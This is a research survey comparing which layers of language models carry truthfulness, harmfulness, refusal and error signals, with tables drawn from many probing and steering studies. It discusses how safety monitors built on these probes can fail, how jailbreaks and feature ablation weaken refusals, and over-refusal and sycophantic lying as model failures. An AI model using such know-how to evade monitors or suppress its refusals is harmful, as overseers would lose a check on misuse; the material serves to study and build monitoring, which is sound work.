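| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 12 (13) | 0.38 | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 13 (13) | 0.33 | 4 of 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 13 (13) | 0.41 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 12 (13) | 0.38 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 33 (33) | 0.41 | 5 of 6 |

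The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B passed on all six topics. Bao and colleagues conclude that only more capable models represent truth consistently. The evidence of inconsistency is strong for Llama-2-7B, in which true and false statements barely separated at any layer except on one topic. Marks and Tegmark had also found clusters based on surface features in that model.

The choice of layer may also explain the results in the middle of the table. Poulis and colleagues found that the general and polarity-dependent directions were equally strong at layer 12 in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. A probe fitted on plain statements at that layer should score near chance on negated ones, and small differences between topics would decide which pass. The threshold was also low, because any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success. Passing on four topics out of six may therefore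 reflect the choice of layer 12 as much as the model, and a probe at a slightly deeper layer could have passed on more topics.

### Unfamiliar wording

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested a different kind of consistency: whether a model's activations still separate true statements from false ones after the statements are reworded. They tested ten models from four families (OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama and Gemma-3). They reworded the statements without changing the facts they concerned, by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating them, changing the word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish. Because they fitted new probes on each reworded set, a fall in AUROC means that the activations separate true from false less well, not that an old probe failed to transfer.

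The AUROC generally fell as the wording's perplexity rose, meaning that the model gave the text a lower probability. On simple true-or-false statements, Haller and colleagues found that the slope of this fall was −0.07 for Gemma-3-4B, −0.17 for Gemma-3-12B, −0.43 for Llama-3.1-8B and −1.53 for Llama-3.1-70B. The largest model was the least robust, which seems to contradict the finding that larger models represent truth more consistently.

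The layers they tested may explain part of this. For all but the smallest model, Haller and colleagues chose the best of six preset layers: 16, 20, 24, 28, the eighth from last and the last. In an 80-layer model, this leaves out every layer between 28 and the eighth from last, including layer 33, which Bao and colleagues found best for Llama-3.1-70B. The probes still scored 0.98 on the original wording, but the negation test shows that a probe on an early layer can score near-perfectly on familiar sentences while relying on surface features. A fair comparison of model sizes would search all layers of each model and choose the layer again for the reworded statements.

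Negation had no effect on these probes in Llama-3.1-8B. The decomposition above predicts this, because a probe fitted on negated statements can use the direction g − q, which separates true negated statements from false ones just as g + q does for plain statements. Translation harmed the probes more than its effect on perplexity would suggest. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, 2025) reports a related limit in two open models, where truth probes generalised poorly to statements written by language models.

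### General and specific truth directions side by side

Some of these results suggest a single truth direction and others suggest many. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that the same model can have both a general truth direction and more specific ones. They fitted probes on five types of truth in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes fitted on any one type worked well on the others but failed on two kinds of lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In one, the model gave up its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the user had asked for false statements, so a true statement counted as the lie.

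A probe fitted on all the types together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues infer that a general direction exists and that probes fitted on one type fail to find it. To find directions specific to one type, they first removed the information all types shared by repeatedly fitting a probe on all types and removing its direction from the activations. They then removed the information only some types shared. They still found directions that separated true from false within a single type and were near chance on the rest.

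It is less clear what the general direction represents. In the dataset where the user asks for falsehoods, true statements are labelled "lie", so a probe that succeeds both there and on ordinary facts cannot be detecting literal truth alone. It may be closer to a signal of whether the model is being honest with the user. The steering results are also a reason for caution, because adding the general direction to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered its preference for correct over incorrect answers, while adding directions specific to one type raised it slightly on average. The general direction may be useful to a monitor even if the model makes little use of it, but the monitor's training data should include every kind of falsehood it has to catch.

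### How much of the depth comes from the task and how much from the model

Within Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, task and wording can move the layer where a truth probe works well by a quarter of the model's depth or more. A probe for plain facts is nearly perfect by layer 8, a relative depth of 0.25, but one that must also handle negation needs a layer near the middle of the model, around 0.5. True and false sums are still hard to tell apart at 0.38, and at layer 25 (0.78) only sums with one operation separate clearly.

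Models differ much less when the statements and the method stay the same. The five base models that Bao and colleagues compared have their best layers between 0.33 and 0.41, and the two models that Long and colleagues studied differ by 0.06. The stage where plain and negated statements separate at right angles comes at 0.30 in Llama-2-13B and 0.38 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though different groups measured the two models. All these gaps are below 0.10, the average gap that chance would produce between two identical 32-layer models with a ten-layer plateau.

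A model's size changes the number of the best layer much more than its relative depth. Bao and colleagues found that the best layer was 12 in Llama-3.1-8B and 33 in Llama-3.1-70B, or relative depths of 0.38 and 0.41. Ying and colleagues used different data and a different selection rule, and also chose layer 33 in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In every pair of base and chat models they tested, the best layer was the same in both.

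For simple statements, most of the known variation in the signal's depth comes from the task, and these studies give no firm evidence that the model also affects it. But the layer comparisons cover only Llama, Mistral and Gemma. Lee and colleagues found the signal for hallucinated answers clearly deeper in Qwen2.5-7B than in Llama-3.1-8B, and the truthfulness signal could differ in the same way. Models can also differ even when their best layers are at the same relative depth. Llama-2-7B matches Llama-3.1-8B in depth but has no truth direction that still works when statements are negated.

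## Harmfulness and refusal: recognising a bad request and declining it

The harmfulness signal is a model's internal information that a request is harmful, and the refusal signal is its internal information that it is about to decline. Unlike the truthfulness signal, both apply to requests such as "How do I kill a Python process?", which are neither true nor false. Killing a Python process only means stopping a computer program, so a model should treat the request as harmless and answer it. It should treat "How do I kill a person?" as harmful and decline. In a model that does so, both signals are absent for the first request and present for the second, which makes them easy to confuse.

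Harmfulness and refusal don't match when a model makes a mistake. Some models refuse the Python question because of the word "kill", an error that researchers call over-refusal. A model may also answer a harmful request, for example when the user writes it as a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training. The harmful requests that a model answers are the most important ones for a misuse monitor to catch, but a probe that reads only the refusal signal would miss them.

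### Why the usual examples cannot separate the two signals

Researchers usually fit harmfulness probes on harmful requests, most of which the model refuses, and harmless ones, most of which it answers. A probe fitted this way can respond to refusal as well as harm. Suppose a harmful request adds a vector h to the activation, a coming refusal adds a vector r, and the two vectors are at right angles. The difference of means between refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones is then h + r. Along this direction, harm alone raises the score by |h|² and refusal alone by |r|². The table uses |h|² = 1 and |r|² = 2.

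| Request | Model's reply | Score along h + r |
|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a Python process? | Answers | 0 |
| How do I kill a Python process? | Refuses | 2 |
| How do I kill a person? | Answers | 1 |
| How do I kill a person? | Refuses | 3 |

The probe perfectly separates the first and last rows, which resemble the usual training examples. Its AUROC over all four rows is 0.75, because it scores the refused Python question higher than the answered question about killing a person.

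Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, fitted probes to the last token of 100 malicious and 100 ordinary harmless prompts in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes were highly accurate across the layers of all three models, but they classed harmless prompts from an over-refusal benchmark much like the malicious ones. They may have detected the coming refusal, or only the alarming vocabulary that the malicious and over-refusal prompts share.

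To separate these explanations, a test needs examples from all four rows of the table, with similar vocabulary in each. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, built a test set with 50 prompts for each row. Tsatsos's prompt groups control for vocabulary but not for refusal. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, a study of an open model family from the research institute Ai2, also warns that a direction can reflect wording or sentence structure instead of harm.

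### Evidence that models carry both signals

Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used steering to tell the two signals apart. Adding the harmfulness direction could lead models to interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while adding the refusal direction tended to make them refuse without reversing their judgement of whether the instruction was harmful. In their summary, they note that a model may internally judge an instruction harmless and still refuse it.

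The signals also appear at different tokens. A chat model receives each request inside a template, whose fixed tokens mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Harmfulness is readable at the last token of the request, while refusal is clearest at the template tokens after it. A probe's token position can therefore determine which signal it detects, even at the same layer.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, extended the comparison to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The cosine between two directions is 1 when they are parallel and 0 when they are at right angles. It was 0.16 between a harm direction read at the end of the request and a refusal direction read further on. When Reblitz-Richardson built both directions at the same token from overlapping examples, the cosine was 0.98. This higher figure mostly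 reflects the choice of examples, as the simple model above would predict.

The steering evidence is less consistent. In Reblitz-Richardson's tests, adding a harm direction flipped 33% of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's judgements and 23% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's. The Llama result disappeared in a more careful test that compared the harm direction with a random one of equal strength, so the causal evidence from this experiment comes only from Qwen. *HARC* (2026) also treats the harm and refusal directions as separable, and presents a training method that ties them together.

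### Thirteen refusal directions from 2024

The best-known evidence on where models represent refusal comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models that are now several generations old. At every layer and every template token after the request, they computed the difference between the model's mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They considered only directions that came from the first 80% of the layers and barely changed the model's behaviour on harmless requests. From these, they chose the one direction per model that had the strongest effect on whether it refused.

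| Model | Layer chosen | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 15 of 24 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 7B | 17 of 32 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 14B | 23 of 40 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 72B | 62 of 80 | 0.78 |
| Yi 6B | 20 of 32 | 0.63 |
| Yi 34B | 37 of 60 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 2B | 10 of 18 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 7B | 14 of 28 | 0.50 |
| Llama-2 7B | 14 of 32 | 0.44 |
| Llama-2 13B | 26 of 40 | 0.65 |
| Llama-2 70B | 21 of 80 | 0.26 |
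| Llama-3 8B | 12 of 32 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3 70B | 25 of 80 | 0.31 |

The depths range from 0.26 to 0.78 and have no simple relationship with model size. In Llama-2, the depth rises from 0.44 in the smallest model to 0.65, then drops to 0.26 in the largest.

Arditi and colleagues chose these layers for their effect on behaviour, so a probe might detect refusal or harmfulness better at other layers, as Bajwa and Poesio found for high-stakes conversations. Arditi and colleagues also excluded the last fifth of each model's layers, because directions there may only encode the opening words of a refusal, such as "I cannot". In Qwen 72B, which has 80 layers, the search stopped at layer 63 and selected layer 62, so a wider search might have selected a later one.

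A second search on the same models shows roughly how stable the chosen layers are. Using different prompts, Joad and colleagues chose layer 14 in Qwen 7B, where Arditi and colleagues had chosen layer 17. In Llama-3 8B they chose layer 12 for one kind of intervention, matching the earlier result, but layer 16 for inducing refusals. These shifts of three or four layers are about a tenth of the depth of a 32-layer model. If ten neighbouring layers worked about equally well, two searches would differ by a similar amount on average by chance, so small differences in the table mean little. Chance variation of that size cannot explain the gap between Llama-2 70B and Qwen 72B, which is half the models' depth.

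### "Safety layers" and an attempt to find them again

In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) used a two-stage method to look for a block of layers rather than a single best layer. They report that a small set of neighbouring layers in the middle of a chat model is crucial for distinguishing malicious requests from normal ones.

At each layer, the first stage measures the angle between the last-token activations of two harmless requests, and the angle between those of a harmless and a harmful request. The two angles are nearly the same in the first few layers. In the middle layers, the gap between them grows quickly as harmful requests separate from harmless ones, then levels off. The layers where the gap grows are the first estimate of the safety layers.

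The second stage uses over-refusal to find the exact edges of the block. It multiplies the weights of the candidate layers by a constant and counts how many of 731 harmless but alarming requests the model refuses. It then extends the block by one layer and counts again. Refusals should rise if the new layer is a safety layer and fall if it is not, so the upper edge is the layer at which the count peaks.

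In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) repeated both stages on four models. In the first stage, each model showed the same three phases at nearly the same layers across ten different sets of harmful requests. In the second stage, however, the upper edge varied with the set of alarming requests they used.

| Model | Layers | Upper edge of the safety layers | Relative depth |
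|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 32 | Peaks at 16, 20, 24 and 29 | 0.50 to 0.91 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | Peaks at 13, 16 and 28 | 0.41 to 0.88 |
| Gemma-2B-it | 18 | No precise peak on the original requests | – |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 32 | Apparently the last layer on the original requests, none on the new ones | – |

Li, Su and colleagues had to write their own test for refusals because the original evaluation code was not available, and this could explain some of the disagreement with the original results. It cannot explain the disagreement between sets of requests, since they used the same test on all of them. The labels from their main test, which used GPT-4 as a judge, also closely matched a human's labels.

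The first stage shows where harmful and harmless requests begin to separate, and so where a probe might first distinguish them, although the two sets may also differ in topic and wording. The second stage tests which layers influence refusal, and only this part failed to replicate. The first result does not imply that a probe must sit inside the block. The gap stays wide after it levels off, so later layers should also carry the distinction, which is consistent with the high accuracy that Zhang and colleagues found across layers.

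### When a model settles on refusing

A direction can be strong at a layer where the model's decision about whether to refuse can still change. Reblitz-Richardson tested how late the decision can change, using pairs of closely matched requests that call for opposite judgements. The test replaces part of one request's activation at a chosen layer with the corresponding part from the other request, then measures the refusal signal just before the reply. If the decision can still change at that layer, the signal should strengthen when harmful content is inserted and weaken when it is removed.

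In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, inserting harmful content at layer 16 moved the refusal signal in a consistent direction in 81% of 36 pairs. Removing it at the same layer did so in only 51%, no better than chance, but removing it between layers 8 and 14 had a consistent effect. Refusal is therefore determined before layer 16 (relative depth 0.50), although inserting harmful content at that layer can still change an answer to a refusal.

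In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, removing harmful content still weakened the signal at the layer where Reblitz-Richardson read each model's refusal direction. This implies that the signal settles at that layer or later in both models. The OLMo result depends entirely on internal signals, because the model refused only about 17% of the most severe harmful requests in a separate behavioural test.

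OLMo also has no single component that produces the refusal signal. The attention part of each layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. The most important head, in layer 16, accounted for 11.7% of the heads' measured contribution to refusal. The top ten accounted for 45%, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. The feedforward parts supplied 38% of what the model writes at the token where it decides whether to refuse.

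Other evidence from Llama suggests that refusal forms gradually. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used a tuned lens, which converts each layer's activation into a prediction of the next token. On open-ended questions about hazardous topics, the probability of a refusal's first word rose gradually from about layer 11 in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They read the refusal direction at layer 11 in Llama (depth 0.34) and at layer 16 of 36 in Qwen (depth 0.44). For Llama, this fits well with Reblitz-Richardson's result: the refusal begins to form around layer 11, while the decision is still open, and is fixed by layer 16.

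In a reasoning model, the decision to refuse may not be settled at any layer by the end of the prompt. GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before replying, and changes to that reasoning made it refuse 7 out of 7 harmless requests and answer 6 out of 10 requests it had refused. The samples are tiny, but they show that this model's decision can still change many tokens after the prompt, and a refusal probe on the prompt alone would miss that change.

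### Different refusals and different harms

Models also refuse requests for reasons other than harm, and these refusals can depend on different layers from refusals of harmful requests. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) compared the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B-IT's refusals of harmful requests with its refusals to answer questions about itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" (the developer's hidden instructions). At layer 20, the directions for the two kinds of refusal were about 75 degrees apart. Khindkar and Povarova then disturbed the features behind each direction at three layers and measured how much more the model complied, on a scale from 0 to 5.

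| Layer | Relative depth | Effect on refusals of harmful requests | Effect on refusals of questions about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 31 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

Refusals of harmful requests depended on layers 20 and 31 but hardly at all on layer 9, while refusals of questions about the model seemed to depend on layer 9 as well. Each test used only 10 to 20 prompts, and the 0.20 result at layer 20 has a confidence interval of −0.15 to 0.55. The evidence that refusals of harmful requests depend on later layers is therefore stronger than the evidence that refusals of questions about the model depend on an early one. Disturbing the harm features at layer 31 also weakened refusals of questions about the model, by 0.65. Khindkar and Povarova suggest that layer 31 is involved more in the wording of refusals than in the reason for them.

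Joad and colleagues compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests that lack necessary details and of tasks the model cannot do. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the directions for two different kinds typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. Steering along any of them raised refusal rates in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. The partial overlap helps to explain this, because if two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, moving an activation along one also moves it half as far along the other.

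Joad and colleagues also found that many kinds of refusal share a core of internal features, while other features are specific to a topic or style. This reconciles the single refusal direction found in 2024 with the many found since, because one direction can control much of refusal even if others also carry it. Intervening on the safety direction alone still left refusal rates of about 0.3 to 0.5 for incomplete or impossible requests. A refusal monitor fitted only on harmful requests could miss some of these other refusals.

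*Harmfulness directions in OLMo* reports that different kinds of harm have related but distinct directions. In *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) examined the features that harmful requests activate at four layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Layer 3 mostly responded to individual words and local cues, layer 7 to concrete scenarios such as making weapons, layer 11 to fraud and deceptive intent, and layer 15 to broader categories such as illegal activity and hate. Drug-related and phishing requests strongly activated features at layer 7, while malware requests stood out more at layer 15. A probe at one layer may therefore recognise some kinds of harm better than others.

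Li, Song and colleagues also looked for the layers that most influence safe replies in 18 languages. They made one layer's attention and feedforward parts 20% stronger or weaker and compared the number of safe replies to 2,000 harmful requests in each language.

| Model | Most sensitive layer across languages | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 of 32 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 9 of 32 | 0.28 |
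| Qwen3-8B | 19 of 36 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-32B | 42 of 64 | 0.66 |

In every model, the second and third most sensitive layers were close to the first in sensitivity. These layers also differed by language. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they were layers 12 and 14 for Japanese and Korean, but 18 and 19 for Dutch. A developer who chooses a layer using only English requests may choose one that works less well for requests in other languages.

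### How wide "the middle" has to be

Researchers often say that refusal is located in the middle layers. One way to test this is to measure how wide a band centred on a relative depth of 0.5 must be to contain all the layers in each set of results.

| Evidence | Relative depths | Share of the layers the band must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Layers chosen by Joad and colleagues, three models | 0.38 to 0.50 | 25% |
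| Refusal directions read by Epifantsev and colleagues, two models | 0.34 and 0.44 | 31% |
| Most sensitive layers across languages, four models | 0.25 to 0.66 | 50% |
| Refusal directions of Arditi and colleagues, 13 models | 0.26 to 0.78 | 55% |
| Both kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B | 0.21 to 0.74 | 57% |
| Upper edges of the safety layers, two models | 0.41 to 0.91 | 81% |
| Sensitive layers for individual languages, four models | 0 to 0.95 | 100% |

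The claim has some support. In Arditi and colleagues' results, 10 of the 13 layers fall in the middle third of their respective models. If the layers were spread at random over the first 80% of each model, we would expect only about five there. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal is also determined by the halfway point.

But a band wide enough for all 13 models runs from 0.225 to 0.775, which rules out little more than the first and last fifths of a model. Arditi and colleagues had excluded the last fifth before they started, so for their data the claim mostly means that refusal directions do not peak in the first fifth. The results that fall outside this band are less reliable because they come from small samples or from searches without a clear peak.

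The claim also fails for the largest models. The three models whose chosen layer falls outside the middle third are Llama-2 70B, Llama-3 70B and Qwen 72B, the only ones in the set with 80 layers. Layer 16 is a reasonable place to start looking for a refusal signal in a 32-layer model, but the chosen layers in these three were 21, 25 and 62, all at least 15 layers from the middle.

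## Errors: is the model's own answer wrong?

A model can answer a harmless question fluently and still be wrong. The error signal is the model's internal information about such mistakes. Probes for this signal read the model's internal state just before or just after it writes an answer.

To build an error probe, researchers ask a model many questions, mark its answers right or wrong, and fit a probe to predict the marks. The probe can succeed by detecting the difficulty of the question, the model's doubt (its uncertainty before it answers), or the correctness of the finished answer. Difficulty is much the same for other models, while doubt varies between them. Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Connecticut?" twice and, because it picks its words partly at random, answers "Hartford" once and "New Haven" once. The question is equally difficult both times, and the model's doubt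 is also the same because it computes identical activations for identical questions, so only the correctness of the answer differs.

A developer can use a probe that detects the model's doubt, or even just the question's difficulty, to send hard questions to a stronger model. But the probe must detect whether the answer is correct in order to flag "New Haven" and let "Hartford" through.

### Doubt before the first word

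In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to activations taken after the question and before the first word of the answer, using models from three families with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes fitted on trivia questions also predicted whether the model would answer correctly on other knowledge datasets, and were more accurate than the models' stated confidence. In models that sometimes replied "I don't know", those replies correlated closely with the probe's score, which suggests that the probe was detecting the model's uncertainty.

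Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a model that produce this doubt in *SCIURus*. They asked each question 32 times and trained a probe on the last layer to predict the share of right answers. They then blanked out the subject of a question, such as a musician's name, by setting its starting vectors to zero. They restored the original activations one place at a time and recorded whether the right answer and the probe's confidence came back. In eight models, including Llama and Gemma models, the answer and the confidence mostly came back together. Doubt therefore seems to arise where the model recalls the fact, rather than in a separate check afterwards.

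The exceptions were mainly questions that contain their own answer. For "What is the owner of Google Street View?", restoring the word "Google" raised the probe's confidence but lowered the probability of the right answer.

### How well a probe can do on difficulty alone

A probe can score well by detecting only how hard a question is, without any information about the particular answer. Suppose a test has 100 easy questions, of which the model gets 90 right, and 100 hard ones, of which it gets 30 right. The probe gives every easy question the same score and every hard question a lower one. Of the 120 right answers, 75% are to easy questions, and of the 80 wrong answers, 87.5% are to hard ones. A random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one with probability 0.75 × 0.875 ≈ 0.66. Another 31% of pairs tie, and ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.81. Within either group of questions,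 it is 0.5.

Many published results lie in this range or not far above it. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) lists error probes with AUROCs from 0.79 to above 0.9 and objects that few of these studies control for difficulty, even though probes can also read difficulty from activations. Some studies control for prompt length instead. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe on the last token of a programming task predicted whether the model's code would pass its tests. The probe's AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. But a short task can be hard, so difficulty could still account for much of the probe's performance.

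Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question removes the problem, because the difficulty is the same for both. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) applies this test to models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. When the probe compared answers to different questions, activations from early in the model's reasoning added little to a baseline that included difficulty. However, they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question. A probe that uses only the question cannot pass this test, because it gives every answer to that question the same score.

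### Refusing or making something up

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) applied a strict control to three instruction-tuned models: Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The 784 questions cover well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the models' training data ends. A model that lacks the answer can decline or confabulate (give a wrong answer fluently and confidently). All the probes read the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything.

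Kazei compared each probe with classifiers that used only features of the prompt, including its words, length, any year it mentioned and, in the most demanding version, the question's hand-assigned category. The margins below are percentage-point differences in accuracy.

| Model | Refusal or wrong answer: peak layer | Margin over prompt features | Right answer or not: peak layer | Margin over guessing the commoner outcome | Margin over prompt features |
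|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 of 28 | 7.4 | 18 of 28 | 12.4 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 19 of 26 | 16.3 | 14 of 26 | 21.6 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 of 28 | 2.2 | 13 of 28 | 24.9 | 2.4 |

The correctness probes lose most of their advantage once the comparison includes prompt features. For example, Llama correctly answered 239 of the 296 questions about earlier facts, but only 1 of the 488 about later events. A rule that used only the date, predicting a right answer for every earlier fact and a wrong one for every later event, would be correct 93% of the time, only slightly less than the probe's 94.3%.

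The refusal probes in Qwen and Gemma keep a clear margin. Their late peaks make sense, because the last layer comes just before the choice of the next word, and Qwen's refusals nearly always open with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff". When Kazei pushed Qwen's activations along the probe's direction, nearly all the wrong answers began with such a phrase, but only about 30% became full refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer.

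The difference in depth between Gemma and the other two models is less certain. In Qwen, every layer from 16 to 28 came within one standard deviation of the peak. That range starts at a relative depth of 0.57, so it includes Gemma's peak at 0.73. In Llama, the probe beats prompt features by too little for its peak layer to mean much.

In Kazei's other tests, the weak correctness result did not hold for every model and dataset. On two standard trivia sets, PopQA and TriviaQA, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, Llama's correctness probe beat the prompt features by 24.9 and 21.3 points, while Qwen3-1.7B's beat them by only 4.4 and 9.6. Size does not explain the gap, because the larger Qwen3-4B's margin on PopQA was only 5.8 points. Refusals explain little of it, since Llama's margins were still 20.8 and 17.7 points after Kazei removed refusals. Llama's probe also worked across question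 sets, keeping on average 81% of its margin over always guessing the more common outcome, while the Qwen and Gemma probes fell below that baseline on average.

These results make it likely that Llama's activations contain information about its upcoming errors that the question's wording does not reveal. That information could still be an estimate of the question's difficulty, if it is more accurate than any estimate the text classifiers can make.

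### The word that makes the answer right or wrong

Kazei's probes were applied before the model had answered, so they could not detect whether the answer was correct. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had measured how much the choice of token matters by letting models answer freely and fitting probes at different points in the text. In the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city…", the exact answer is "Hartford", because changing that word changes whether the reply is right. They chose the best layer separately for each token position, so the differences between the AUROCs below come from the token and not from a badly chosen layer.

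| Token read | Mistral-7B-Instruct, trivia | Mistral-7B-Instruct, maths | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trivia | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The error signal was strong just after the question, faded as the model wrote, peaked at the exact answer and rose again more weakly near the end. The early signal probably reflects doubt or difficulty, and the later peak adds information about the answer itself. Probes usually worked best on middle to later layers. Orgad and colleagues also found that a probe trained on one kind of task often failed on tasks requiring a different skill, so a developer cannot assume that an error probe for trivia will detect mistakes in arithmetic.

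Even a probe applied at the exact answer may use different information in different cases. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, blocked attention from the question's key words to all later tokens in 12 models. In some cases this changed the probe's prediction, so the prediction had depended on the question. In others the prediction stayed the same, and it barely changed even when the researchers gave the model only its own answer, without the question. The cases that depended on the question tended to involve well-known subjects and accurate answers, while the others more often involved obscure subjects.

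This is a reason for caution about the obscure subjects. A reply such as "It is Columbia" can't be judged right or wrong without the question. Unless the reply restates the question, a probe that works without it must be using something that only correlates with errors, perhaps the way the model phrases a guess.

### A best layer that keeps moving

Choosing the layer is a separate problem. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, studied five models: Llama-3.1-8B in its base and instruction-tuned versions, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The questions came from five datasets. TriviaQA and HotpotQA test recall of facts from memory, while CoQA, SQuAD and PsiLoQA supply a passage containing the answer. For the two instruction-tuned models, they added two sets of news and document summaries.

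For each question, the model wrote an answer of at most 30 tokens. Wang and colleagues marked it right if it matched the reference exactly, and otherwise used another language model to judge it. They then trained a small neural network at every layer to predict this label from the activation at the answer's last token. The layer with the highest AUROC was always an intermediate one, but which one varied substantially between datasets and between models.

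To avoid training a probe at every layer, the researchers looked for a property of the activations that would identify a good layer without labels. They chose intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe a set of points without losing much information. For example, points along a bent wire each have three coordinates in space, but their intrinsic dimension is one because the distance along the wire is enough to locate them.

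The estimate uses only distances. For each activation at a given layer, one finds the distance r₁ to the nearest other activation and the distance r₂ to the second nearest, and divides r₂ by r₁. In a space of intrinsic dimension d,

share of activations with r₂/r₁ greater than x = x^(−d).

The dimension is 1 if half the ratios are above 2, 2 if a quarter are, and 3 if an eighth are. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve. In these models, the curve tended to have one peak in the middle and another, often higher, near the end. Wang and colleagues suggest that the middle peak reflects the meaning of the text, while the late peak reflects the details of wording that the model needs to predict the next token. They therefore choose the first peak if it passes a check on the layers after it.

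An invented model with 12 layers shows how the check works.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 6 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 12 | 15 | 19 | 18 |

The curve has peaks at layers 2, 6 and 11. The rule checks them in order, comparing each with a fixed number of layers after it, here three. It discards a peak if the dimension rises at every step across those layers and ends above the peak. After layer 2, where the dimension is 9, the next three values are 8, 10 and 13. They rise throughout and end above 9, so the rule discards layer 2 as a minor peak within a longer rise. After layer 6, the values fall from 15 to 14 to 12, so the rule selects layer 6. Taking the highest dimension would have selected layer 11. If the rule discards every peak, it selects the earliest one.

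A longer window is not always stricter, because the rise has to be unbroken. With a window of five, the values after layer 2 are 8, 10, 13, 16 and 15. The fall from 16 to 15 breaks the rise, so the rule keeps layer 2. On real curves, window length usually made little difference. Wang and colleagues looked ahead seven layers in most models and three in the smallest.

### What the rule gains

On average, the selected layer gave a higher AUROC than the last layer, and one close to that of the best layer a full search could find. The table compares the rule with two alternatives, averaged over the five question datasets. Choosing by validation loss is itself a full search, because it means training a probe at every layer and keeping the one with the smallest error on held-out examples.

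| Model | Highest dimension | Lowest validation loss | First lasting peak | First lasting peak, read at the end of the first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.684 | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.875 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.807 | 0.846 | 0.853 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.737 | 0.785 | 0.790 | 0.858 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.724 | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.834 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.648 | 0.711 | 0.706 | 0.786 |

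The look-ahead rule clearly beats choosing by highest dimension, but on questions it is at most 0.01 better than the search by validation loss. It also saves little time, taking about 10 seconds for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, against 30 for the search. A developer still needs labelled answers to fit the final probe. The rule was more useful for finding errors in summaries, where it averaged 0.771 against 0.712 for the search in Mistral, and 0.608 against 0.591 in Llama.

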